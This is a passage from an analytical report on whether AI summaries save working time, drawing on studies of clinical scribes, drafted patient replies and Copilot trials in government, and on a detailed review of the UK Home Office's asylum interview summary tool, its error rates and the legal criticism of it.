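Catching errors also depends on checking the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI drafts that contained errors, with a limit on how many times it could consult the source. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. If each draft had nine lines and one error, checking lines at random would have caught 11% with one lookup and 33% with three. The model was therefore fairly good at guessing where to look, but it had to check every line to catch all the errors.

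The AI reviewer also trusted drafts too much when it was misinformed. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts had errors, but 30% actually did, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft on average. Checking less is sensible if errors are rare, so the mistake was in what it had been told. An office should be sure that a tool is 97% accurate before telling its staff or its software so.

Using a second model to review drafts also adds expense and time. In another of the experiments, having a smaller model write drafts and then reviewing them cost 2.2 times as much as having Claude Sonnet 5.5 write the text alone, and took 3.2 times as long. No errors got through either way, so the test could not show whether the review reduces errors. For easy material, it may be simpler to use the better model from the start.

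On harder material, AI reviewers miss many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, and together the systems caught 93. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems caught roughly half of the errors planted in scientific papers. Different models miss different errors, so running several can help. However, Litvak did not count false alarms, each of which a person has to check.

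All seven errors that no system caught were deletions. The reviewing systems had only the altered papers, much like a manager who has only the summary. A checker that also has the source could find such gaps if asked to look for missing facts as well as unsupported ones.

### Errors in other people's summaries

Readers also miss errors in text written by people. Loftus and her colleagues demonstrated the misinformation effect decades before LLMs existed, and Sim and colleagues found it equally strong whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the summary. Only the stated author differed in that comparison, however. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the plausible concern that LLMs' fluent, assured style makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

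In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians. Nobody planted the errors, so these counts don't show how many went unnoticed in either kind.

People don't always check a colleague's summary against the source before relying on it. In the breast surgery study, half of the surgeons who answered a survey said they read a physician assistant's summary of the patient's history before they opened the record. They might then read the record with the summary in mind, much as the officer does with an AI draft. But a surgeon can ask the assistant what a sentence means or where it came from, and over time learns which assistants are careful.

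Researchers could plant the same errors in summaries by people and by LLMs, then give reviewers the source and a normal amount of time to review each summary. Until someone tests this directly, there is little reason to assume that people catch errors in a colleague's summary much more reliably than in an LLM's.

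## Whether AI summaries save working time

Checking a summary takes time, and readers who do it still miss some errors. The third premise of the argument that AI summaries add work is that going back to the source uses up the time the summary saved. The ASIC assessors expected this, but nobody timed them. Researchers have since timed doctors working with AI summaries and drafts, and governments have asked officials how much time they think AI saves them.

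### Checking time and the cost of an error

**Net time saving** = time the task takes without AI − time to read, check and correct the AI summary − (chance of a missed error × time the error later costs)

Suppose an official needs 60 minutes to read a report and summarise it herself. If AI writes the summary, she spends 5 minutes reading it, 40 checking it fully against the report and 5 correcting it. That comes to 50 minutes, so she saves 10.

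Checking takes most of the 50 minutes, so she may be tempted to shorten it. With a 10-minute spot check, the job takes 20 minutes and she saves 40. But suppose the spot check leaves a 10% chance of an error that later takes 480 minutes, or a working day, to fix. That adds an average of 48 minutes to the job, for a net loss of 8 minutes.

The spot check would break even if the chance of missing an error were about 8.3% (40 ÷ 480). People can also miss things in a careful full check, and even a 2% chance of missing the same error would lose her 9.6 minutes on average, nearly all of the 10 she saved.

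Nine times out of ten the official gains 40 minutes, and one time in ten she or a colleague loses 440. The average is a loss of 8 minutes, but it would not feel like a loss to her, and she would probably say that AI saves her time.

Her own summaries can contain errors too. If a summary she wrote by hand had a 5% chance of the same error, it would take an average of 84 minutes (60 + 24), including time lost to the error, compared with 68 for the spot-checked AI summary (20 + 48). The AI summary would then save 16 minutes on average, even though it is twice as likely to contain the error.

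### What the official would have done otherwise

The calculation changes if the official was never going to write a summary. Suppose reading the report takes 35 of the 60 minutes and everything else stays the same.

| Without AI, the official would | Time without AI | Net saving with a full check | Net saving with a spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report and summarise it | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | −8 minutes |
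| Read it and write nothing | 35 minutes | −15 minutes | −33 minutes |
| Not read it | 0 minutes | −50 minutes | −68 minutes |

If she only needs to know what the report says, reading it is quicker than fully checking a summary of it. Skipping the check would save her 30 minutes, but she would save time overall only if the time-consuming error occurred in fewer than one in 16 summaries.

A summary can't save time for someone who would not have read the report at all. It may still be worth having, because the reader learns roughly what is in the report. But an office that circulates AI summaries of documents nobody used to read is giving its staff more to do, however good the summaries are.

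### Doctors timed from start to finish

In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) timed the whole writing process, including checking and correction. In a randomised trial, 17 eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital each produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Eight of them edited drafts from an LLM tool, and nine wrote the documents themselves from similar templates. Experts scored each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been written.

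| | Discharge summaries | Referral letters |
|---|---|---|
| Time with an AI draft, compared with writing by hand | 59 seconds less | 53 seconds more |
| Quality when written by hand | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality of AI drafts that doctors had edited | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Quality of unedited AI drafts | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Neither difference in time was statistically significant. Together they amount to about six seconds saved per patient, so checking and editing took up nearly all the time the drafts saved. The third premise was therefore roughly true in Kyoto, but the drafts didn't add work overall. The doctors produced better documents in the same time, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the referral letters, not for the discharge summaries.

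Skipping the edits would have been much faster, but it would have given the hospital worse documents than its doctors write by hand.

The trial included only 17 doctors, so it could have missed a useful time saving. Writing a discharge summary by hand took a little over seven minutes, and the results are compatible with the tool doing anything from saving two and a half minutes to adding half a minute. The tool used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model chosen for speed. A stronger model would presumably have left less to correct. The eye department had helped develop the tool.

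Takayama and colleagues suggest that referrals took longer because doctors have their own ways of writing them and had to reword the template. The order of the tasks may also have contributed. Every doctor did the discharge summary first, so those who had written it by hand already knew the case and could write the referral in under three minutes, while those with AI drafts had a second draft to check.

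Better drafts do not necessarily take less time to check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians rated AI drafts for 24 cases about as good as their own reports but did not report a significant time saving. They had to verify all of the content because they were responsible for it. A better model reduces correction time and the risk of a missed error, but reviewers spend less time checking only if they check less.

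Software that flags likely problems may not shorten the check either. In a small randomised study in *CARE* (2026), clinicians compared AI summaries with their sources, marked missing facts and edited the text. This took 11.4 minutes per summary without flags and 11.3 minutes with them. It is mildly encouraging that the flags added no time, since clinicians had about 25 per summary to consider. The flags could still be useful if they help people find more omissions in the same time.

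### Summaries for people who only need to read

Doctors often read a patient's record without having to summarize it, so an AI summary can save them less time. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. The physicians had the record for every patient and, for some, also an AI summary with references to the notes.

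The physicians took an average of 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy was about the same, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it. Practice reduced the time far more than the summary did, from 12.5 minutes for their first patient to 8.6 for their last. Yet seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time.

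AI summaries may save physicians time. Physicians who answered more questions from the summary alone finished faster and were no less accurate. But this doesn't prove that relying on the summary made them faster, because they may have gone back to the record for hard questions, which would have taken longer anyway.

*The Daily Dose* (2026), an evaluation of automated patient summaries for cancer specialists, also found that perceived time savings did not consistently mean less time reading charts. Users estimated that they saved about 560 minutes a day in total. The summaries may have helped them prepare and organise their day, which is useful even if it saves no time.

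In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals reviewed data collected by patients, such as readings from wearable devices. The AI features they used, including summaries, did not significantly increase their workload.

### Notes from recorded visits

An AI scribe records a patient's visit and summarises the conversation in a draft clinical note, which the clinician then edits. The clinician would otherwise have to write the note, so there is more time to save. The draft is also easier to check, because the clinician was present at the visit.

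Two randomised trials measured the effect with data from the hospitals' record software. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial at UCLA in which 238 doctors used Nabla, used Microsoft's DAX Copilot or carried on as usual. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial run from the University of Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe at different times, in random order. Neither paper lists funding from the scribes' makers.

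*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) was a larger, non-randomised study of 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, of whom 1,809 adopted an AI scribe. The researchers compared changes in the adopters' time with changes in the other clinicians' time. Most adopters had chosen to take part, so they may have differed from the others in ways the analysis couldn't account for.

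| Scribe and setting | Change in time spent on notes | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla, UCLA | 9.5% less than the control group | Yes |
| DAX Copilot, UCLA | 1.7% less than the control group | No |
| Abridge, Wisconsin | About 22 minutes less a day | Yes |
| Several scribes, five health systems | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled patient time | Yes |

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors given the AI scribe Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49. But the control group, who had no scribe, also became 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds of the saving can be credited to Nabla.

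*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* (2025) describes a study in which time per note fell from 5.3 minutes to 4.8 for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users. The scribe's real saving was about 12 seconds per note, because non-users also got 18 seconds faster. A before-and-after comparison of users alone would have shown a saving of 30 seconds.

The UCLA average also includes visits without the scribe, because doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those, it was about 78 seconds per visit (23 ÷ 0.295). *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found a similar saving of 73 seconds of documentation time per patient when doctors used a scribe, after adjusting for differences between patients. Doctors may have picked the visits that suited the scribe best, so using it for everyone might save less per visit.

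The effect on work outside scheduled hours is less certain. In Wisconsin, this work fell by half an hour a day, but most of the drop came from a few extreme values. Without the top 3% of observations, the drop was about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and no longer statistically significant. Rotenstein and colleagues found a drop of 3 minutes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time, which could have been due to chance.

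Surveys give more favorable results. The urgent-care journal JUCM describes a study of 263 clinicians whose after-hours documentation fell by 0.90 hours a week after 30 days with a scribe. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* notes that several of the study's authors had ties to Abridge. The figure is plausible, since it works out to about 11 minutes per working day, the same as the adjusted estimate from Wisconsin. But the study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction was due to the scribe.

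### Drafted replies to patients

Some hospitals use LLMs to draft replies to patients' messages. Although this is mainly drafting rather than summarizing, the LLM still has to pick out what matters in the message and the patient's record. These tools provide useful evidence about working time because the software logs time spent reading and writing separately.

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale et al., 2024) analysed 10,679 replies by 122 physicians. Median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds in the group that received AI drafts first, from 25 to 32 in a group that received them later, and from 21 to 23 in a group that never received them. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, the drafts had no effect on the time spent replying but made the replies significantly longer.

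*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) found a trade-off between reading and writing.

| How the clinician replied | Median time before starting | Median time writing | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Kept more than a tenth of the AI draft | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Kept less than a tenth of the AI draft | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

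Clinicians who used the draft spent 19 more seconds before they started writing and saved 14 seconds of writing, so their total time was about the same. (The medians for the two stages don't add up to the median total.) Those who threw most of the draft away got no benefit from the extra reading. The clinicians chose how to reply, so the messages may have differed in difficulty from row to row.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. It reports that measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch.

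### Copilot and consultations in government

Microsoft 365 Copilot summarises documents and meetings, but it also drafts emails, searches files and analyses spreadsheets. An overall figure for time saved with Copilot is therefore weak evidence of how much time its summaries save.

The Australian government tested Copilot from January to June 2024, around the time of ASIC's trial. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* reports that 69% of the officials who answered a survey agreed that it made them faster, and 40% said they could shift time to higher-level work. The main finding was a "perceived improvement" in summarising, drafting and searching. One in three participants used Copilot daily. The reported gains are opinions, and the officials in the invented example above would also have had good reason to give a favourable one.

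In late 2024, the UK's Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade observed staff doing set tasks in its own trial. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than other staff, but they were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel. The result for summarising is good, though the set tasks didn't measure the later effects of missed errors. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

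AI could save much more time on public consultations, the subject of ASIC's trial. *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from MHCLG, the UK ministry responsible for planning, describes PlanAI, a tool that summarises responses to local planning consultations. In a first trial, the time needed for analysis fell from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes.

A planning officer could hardly check the program's work in sixteen minutes against responses that take 18.5 hours to analyse by hand, so the figure probably leaves out most of the checking. Even so, an officer could spend a whole working day on checks and still save more than ten hours. For a task this long, the time saved depends less on a few minutes of checking than on whether the summaries miss objections that the council later has to deal with.

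Three New Zealand ministries, including the Ministry of Education, worked with Victoria University of Wellington on *Trialling large language models to summarise responses to public consultations*, which compared three models. The Home Office's reported saving of 23 minutes per asylum case comes from a narrower task, summarising one interview at a time.

### Where the saved minutes go

Saving time on one task doesn't always shorten the working day. In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians with a scribe spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes but only 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the saved time reading earlier notes, checking documentation or answering messages. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the pattern fits other findings. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes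 on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation time in simulated visits by 69% but did not significantly shorten the visits.

Part of the reason is that the savings come in small pieces. A doctor who saves 23 seconds on each of 20 notes gains less than eight minutes over the day, too little for another appointment. Clinicians in the five health systems did see about half a patient more per week after they adopted a scribe. This was worth roughly $167 a month per clinician in fees, before the cost of the scribe.

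The same thing happens outside medicine. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time, roughly an hour a week, but the chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations.

The hour may still have been saved. An employee on a fixed contract who finishes a summary early will usually start on something else, and records of hours can't show whether the next task was useful. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024 and covered every use of chatbots, so they are a poor guide to how much time summaries by current models can save.

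Employers can save money when AI does work they were paying someone else to do. The health system in Wisconsin paid for virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, for 250 clinicians before it adopted AI scribes widely. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians with virtual scribes has fallen to 35 and that costs are down by $4.4 million. Little of this saving came from clinicians spending less time on notes.

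AI scribes may have benefits other than saving time. Rebecca Mishuris, the senior author of the study of five health systems, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain why clinicians with scribes feel less burnt out. At UCLA, doctors using DAX saved no significant time on notes but still reported a lighter workload than the control group.

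### Work passed on to colleagues

If the official in the example passes on her summary unchecked, a colleague might spend a day dealing with an error in it, yet her own timesheet would still show a saving of 55 minutes. An estimate of the time saved therefore has to include the time of everyone who uses the summary.

Evidence on whether AI summaries save working time comes mostly from surveys. In September 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford University published a survey of 1,150 American office workers. In it, 40% said that in the past month they had received "workslop", the researchers' word for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Recipients estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case.

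These figures need some caution. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they worry about how their staff use AI. The recipients had to guess that AI had produced the work and estimate the time from memory. The survey covered all kinds of work, not just summaries, and had no comparable figure for bad work by people, which colleagues have always had to fix. It makes it plausible that the problem is common, but it can't show how much of the time saved by AI summaries is offset by extra work for other people.

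There is better evidence that AI-written text can make later summaries worse. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), when LLMs summarised patient records containing wordy AI-written notes, the summaries became longer and the source supported a smaller share of their claims. Notes that an AI had only reworded had almost no such effect, so the extra content was probably the cause. A doctor who saves a minute by accepting a padded note may leave the next reader with a longer and less reliable summary.

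### Who saved the most time

AI summaries saved the most time for clinicians who had spent the longest reading records without them. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, measured how long 17 clinicians at NYU Langone Health spent reading records before and after they received AI summaries of earlier notes. The average fell by 18 seconds per visit, which was not statistically significant. The six clinicians who had spent the longest reading saved 49 seconds per visit, while the other 11 saved one second.

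Some of that difference may be regression to the mean. People with unusually high times in one period tend to have lower ones in the next even if nothing changes, and the study had no control group. The clinicians may also have saved time by reading less of the source, since five of the 22 in the pilot said they sometimes skipped full notes because of the summary. Users marked 19% of rated summaries as too short or missing important information, so clinicians who skipped the notes risked missing something they needed.

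In the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, clinicians who used their AI scribe in at least half of their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on notes per 8 hours of scheduled patient time, compared with 10 fewer for other adopters. Only about a third of adopters used it that often. The people whom a scribe helps most are likely to use it most, so making everyone use one wouldn't necessarily save everyone 27 minutes. Savings also varied by specialty, from 27 minutes for primary care clinicians to 7 for surgeons.

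New users can lose time at first. I.M. Matters (2025) reports on a primary care programme in which a virtual scribe checked the AI's notes. The clinicians' after-hours work was 32% above its starting level on day 10 but 42% below it by day 50. These figures leave out the virtual scribe's time, so the programme's overall saving was smaller than 42%. Short trials may miss savings that come with practice. This may apply to the Kyoto test, because the doctors there had not been using their tool routinely beforehand.

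None of these trials measured the time later lost to missed errors, which would reduce any saving. UCLA's doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, appeared "occasionally". At 23 seconds saved per note, one uncorrected error that wastes an hour of someone's time would cancel the savings from about 157 notes. A clinic could check a sample of its finished notes to find out whether such errors occur less often than that.

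## Asylum interview summaries at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has recorded the quality of one AI summary tool, the checks on it and the time it saved, first in a pilot and then in everyday use. The records have gaps, and campaigners obtained some only through freedom of information requests, but few organisations have released as much. The main difficulty is that the Home Office measured the time saving when specialists were checking every summary before use, and they no longer appear to do so.

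### The tool and its readers

People who claim asylum in the UK are interviewed about what happened to them and why they are afraid to go home. Staff usually record the interview and type it up, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. A caseworker then decides the claim from the transcript, any other evidence and official information about the person's home country.

*Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from lawyers at Cloisters, explains that the caseworker must take everything material into account. The standard of proof for the risk of persecution is only a "reasonable likelihood". One short answer in a long interview can therefore change the outcome.

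The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to turn the interview transcript into a short summary, which is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case or remember it. A caseworker who also did the interview can compare the summary with memory, but often someone else did the interview, and staff turnover makes this more likely. The Electronic Immigration Network, which provides information on immigration law, reports that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, typically after about 11 months in the role.

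The transcripts are also difficult to summarise. The law lecturer Bhavya Johari points out that asylum testimony is often fragmented by trauma and passes through an interpreter, and that an LLM will write coherent prose even when the source is not coherent. Caseworkers have to judge whether the claimant is credible, so a tidy summary could make a confused account look more consistent than it was, and a wrong date could make an honest claimant appear to contradict herself.

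### Twenty-three minutes

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two eight-week phases, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second. In each phase, 15 worked without it for comparison. Across both phases, the caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

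Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. These figures imply about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool (23 ÷ 0.32) and 49 with it.

This saving is large compared with those in the timed studies of doctors, but the evidence for it is weaker. The caseworkers reported their own times and knew whether they had the tool. The Home Office chose the two units because they were available, so they may not be typical. With 15 people in each comparison group, a few slow readers could have moved the average by several minutes, and the evaluation gives no margin of error.

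Of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase, 26 answered the survey. The Home Office left out the second phase because only six of its 45 caseworkers replied. Among the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If this figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

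Some caseworkers said in interviews that the tool saved them very little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left references out to make the pilot technically simpler. An Open Rights Group page attributes this complaint to a different Home Office tool, one that searches policy documents, and says that the missing references created extra verification work, a claim the evaluation doesn't make.

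### The specialists' time

Technical specialists checked every summary in the pilot before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

Of every 100 summaries the tool wrote, 91 reached a caseworker and saved 23 minutes each. The other nine saved nothing, so the average saving was about 21 minutes per summary written, before counting any of the specialists' time.

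The evaluation doesn't report how long the specialists spent checking summaries. If they took 10 minutes per summary, the net saving was about 11 minutes, and if they took 21, there was no saving. If a specialist took as long to check a summary as a caseworker took to review the transcript without the tool, the Home Office lost about 51 minutes per case. A proper search for missing information requires reading the transcript, so the pilot could well have used more staff time than it saved. That would be acceptable in a trial, where the checking is part of the research, but it would make 23 minutes a poor estimate of the time saved by the whole process.

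Removing the faulty summaries may also have made the time saving look larger. If the tool did worst on long or confusing interviews, those cases were dropped from the group that used the tool but kept in the comparison group, so some of the 23 minutes saved could reflect easier transcripts.

Because specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be bad, the pilot can show little about what happens when a caseworker relies on one. Reviewers sampled decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion were "sustained", which presumably means that they passed the department's quality assessment. None of the reasons given for the decisions that weren't sustained concerned the tool. The legal opinion treats this as a mere comparison of outcomes, which seems a little unfair, since the Home Office says it used its ordinary quality assessment system. But the evaluation doesn't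 give the number of decisions reviewed.

The Home Office called the pilots small, said it needed a larger sample to judge value for money, and recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout. It also said the pilot was too small to test fully whether the tool affected some groups of claimants differently.

### 203 summaries

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. A few days earlier, an MP had asked what the Home Office was doing to keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, replied in a written answer, *Asylum*, that caseworkers had to read all the evidence and that the department regularly checked interviews and decisions. He did not mention anyone screening the summaries before caseworkers saw them.

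Specialists checked some of the summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a freedom of information response covering April to July. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

That leaves 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed the first review. The most likely explanation, though this is a guess, is that specialists flagged them for the second review without giving a verdict. If so, 64 summaries (45 + 19) should have gone to second review, eight more than the 56 reported, so some may still have been waiting when the Home Office replied. Excluding the 19 would raise the failure rate to 24%, and counting them all as failures would raise it to 32%.

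The second review may give a better estimate, because it was presumably more thorough. The 30 summaries that failed it are 15% of the 203. Illingworth describes them as failing again, but some may have been among those flagged the first time. Both reviews found a higher rate than the 9% that Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports for the pilot.

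| | 2024 pilot | After the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that specialists checked | All of them, before use | A sample of 203 |
| Share rejected | 9% | 22% at first review, 15% after the second |
| Grounds for rejection | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |

The two rates measure slightly different things, so the difference between them doesn't prove that the tool got worse. The Home Office may also have changed the model or the prompt in between, and the later summaries came from all its caseworkers' cases, not from two units.

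The specialists may not have chosen the 203 summaries at random. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* calls the process "dip sampling", which only means checking a small selection. If the selection was random, the true failure rate at first review was probably between 17% and 28%. If the specialists looked mainly at summaries that had caused concern, the rate for all summaries could be much lower.

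Open Rights Group also objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of summaries. This estimate is probably too low. It comes from dividing the 203 summaries checked by about 70,000, which is four months of the department's average monthly caseload of 17,515, but the tool was in general use for only about three of those months. The backlog had only 62,171 cases in September 2025, so adding up the monthly caseloads must count many cases more than once. Nobody has published the number of summaries. If the sample was random, 203 is enough to estimate the failure rate roughly, but checking a sample doesn't catch the faulty summaries outside it.

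Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool wrote only 5,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 750 bad ones. Caseworkers either didn't notice most of the problems or didn't report them. The doctors who left two-thirds of planted errors uncorrected make the first explanation plausible, but busy staff may also correct a mistake in their heads without reporting it.

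### Omissions on the marking form

The specialists score each summary on five criteria. According to the freedom of information response, a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for consistency, which measures whether its facts match the transcript. A summary can't fail for a low score on relevance, which covers whether it leaves out the most important facts.

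Suppose a claimant says on page 31 that police came to her brother's house looking for her after she had left the country. The visit may be the best evidence that she would be in danger if she returned. A summary that leaves it out but describes her political activity correctly could still score full marks for consistency. It could also be judged useful for orientation, because it would give a caseworker a fair idea of what the case is about.

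A specialist using the form might fail such a summary as not useful, but that would depend on their own idea of usefulness. In the pilot, missing information was itself a reason to remove a summary. Since LLMs often leave out more than they invent, the 22% may well understate how many summaries lacked something important.

The Home Office presumably has the relevance scores for all 203 summaries. Publishing them would show how often specialists thought an important fact was missing, without anyone having to check another transcript.

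### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The critics' main argument about time is that the Home Office can't save it while also having caseworkers check the summaries properly. According to the legal opinion, it is "difficult to conceive" how the tool could save time if caseworkers had to read the whole transcript to confirm each summary. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, because the 23 minutes were spent reviewing transcripts.

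Ministers reply that caseworkers still read everything, and Norris told parliament that they must do so before deciding a claim. The Home Office said it wouldn't tell claimants about the tool because the summary was an additional aid and the caseworker still had to review the full transcript. More recently, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said that AI tools only helped caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that trained caseworkers made the decisions.

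The critics slightly overstate their case, because the saving is compatible with caseworkers reading every page, though it doesn't show that they did. Reviewing a transcript can include reading it, going back to find an answer, and rereading it weeks later before writing the decision. A summary could shorten the searching and rereading without replacing the first reading, and caseworkers in the pilot did describe it as a refresher. The implied 49 minutes is also enough to read a 50-page transcript at about a page a minute, which is fast but possible, and many transcripts are presumably shorter.

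A larger gap in the ministers' reply is that requiring caseworkers to read the transcript doesn't ensure that they do, and even those who read it may not compare it with the summary. According to Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the Home Office doesn't require them to check the summary against the transcript. A caseworker could obey the rule by reading the summary first and then skimming the transcript with the summary's version of events already in mind. To look for over-reliance in the pilot, the Home Office interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people are poor judges of this, as shown by the participants who underestimated the effect of AI summaries of product reviews.

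The department's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents, but according to Illingworth, ministers have confirmed that they don't cover the summary itself. A reviewer may therefore see that a decision overlooks a police visit recorded on page 31 without learning that the summary left it out.

The legal opinion suggests using software that records each step of the decision, including whether the caseworker opened the transcript. These records couldn't prove that a caseworker read the whole transcript, but they could show when one hadn't, such as when a claim was decided after two minutes with a 50-page transcript. The Home Office could also use them to compare how long caseworkers take with and without the tool, instead of relying on the caseworkers' own logs.

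The lawyers also suggest an index that lists, for example, the paragraphs in which a claimant describes torture. This would fit the spokesperson's description of a navigation aid better than a summary without references does. An index can also miss a paragraph, but it sends the caseworker to the claimant's own words, so the caseworker can't mistake the model's wording for evidence.

Open Rights Group argues in *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* that writing a summary helps caseworkers organise their thoughts, and that they lose this benefit when a tool writes it for them. This is plausible for caseworkers who used to write their own summaries, but the pilot measured only the time spent reviewing transcripts, and nobody has tested whether caseworkers' reasoning changed.

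### Errors that claimants cannot correct

A claimant or her lawyer can obtain the transcript and the recording, but they don't see the summary, and the Home Office doesn't tell them it exists. The legal opinion recommends showing it to them before the decision. Claimants know best what they said, so they could catch omissions that a caseworker would miss and save the caseworker an extra hour of looking for them. Reading their corrections would take some time, as would translating the summary for claimants who don't read English.

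Most people refused asylum can appeal to a judge, and because the Home Office gives its decisions in writing, they can challenge an error without knowing that it came from a summary. If the refusal misstates what the claimant said, her lawyer can point to the transcript. If it never mentions the police visit, the lawyer has to notice the gap, but can still raise it. Johari therefore goes too far in arguing that hiding the summary makes the right of appeal empty because nobody can challenge an error in a document they don't know about. The stronger complaint is that the claimant has to wait for an appeal, and the public pays for a hearing that a short correction might have avoided.

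The legal opinion cites a newspaper estimate of about £4,000 per appeal. Assuming an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30, the 23 minutes saved per case are worth £11.50, so the tool would save public money only if its errors caused fewer than about one avoidable appeal in every 350 cases. Nobody has shown that the summaries cause appeals.

The legal opinion is more conditional than the campaign around it. It accepts that AI can be used in asylum cases without breaching the ban on torture and inhuman treatment in the European Convention on Human Rights, if there are adequate safeguards and a person really makes the decision. It considers a breach likely without adequate measures to stop caseworkers relying on inaccurate summaries or missing material facts. It also says that claimants' inability to contest an incorrect summary may breach data protection law. The opinion is advice to an organisation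 that wants the tool suspended, and a court could disagree.

Open Rights Group also questions whether the tool has made the system faster. It found that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Neither figure is strong evidence about the tool's effect. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June, so caseworkers may have had fewer cases to decide, and clearing older cases raises the average wait. A saving of 23 minutes would also be too small to notice in a wait of weeks or months.

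Better evidence may come from the borders inspector or the Home Office. The inspector, who reported last year that the effectiveness and reliability of one of the tools varied, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect next year. The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations, but it may be using a different model by then. The current model is GPT-4o according to Open Rights Group's documents, but Bot Mutiny, summarising WIRED, identifies it as the older GPT-4 and reports that OpenAI will retire it in January. If the Home Office has to replace the model, its specialists will need to check a new sample, because the failure rates from 2026 won't apply to the replacement.
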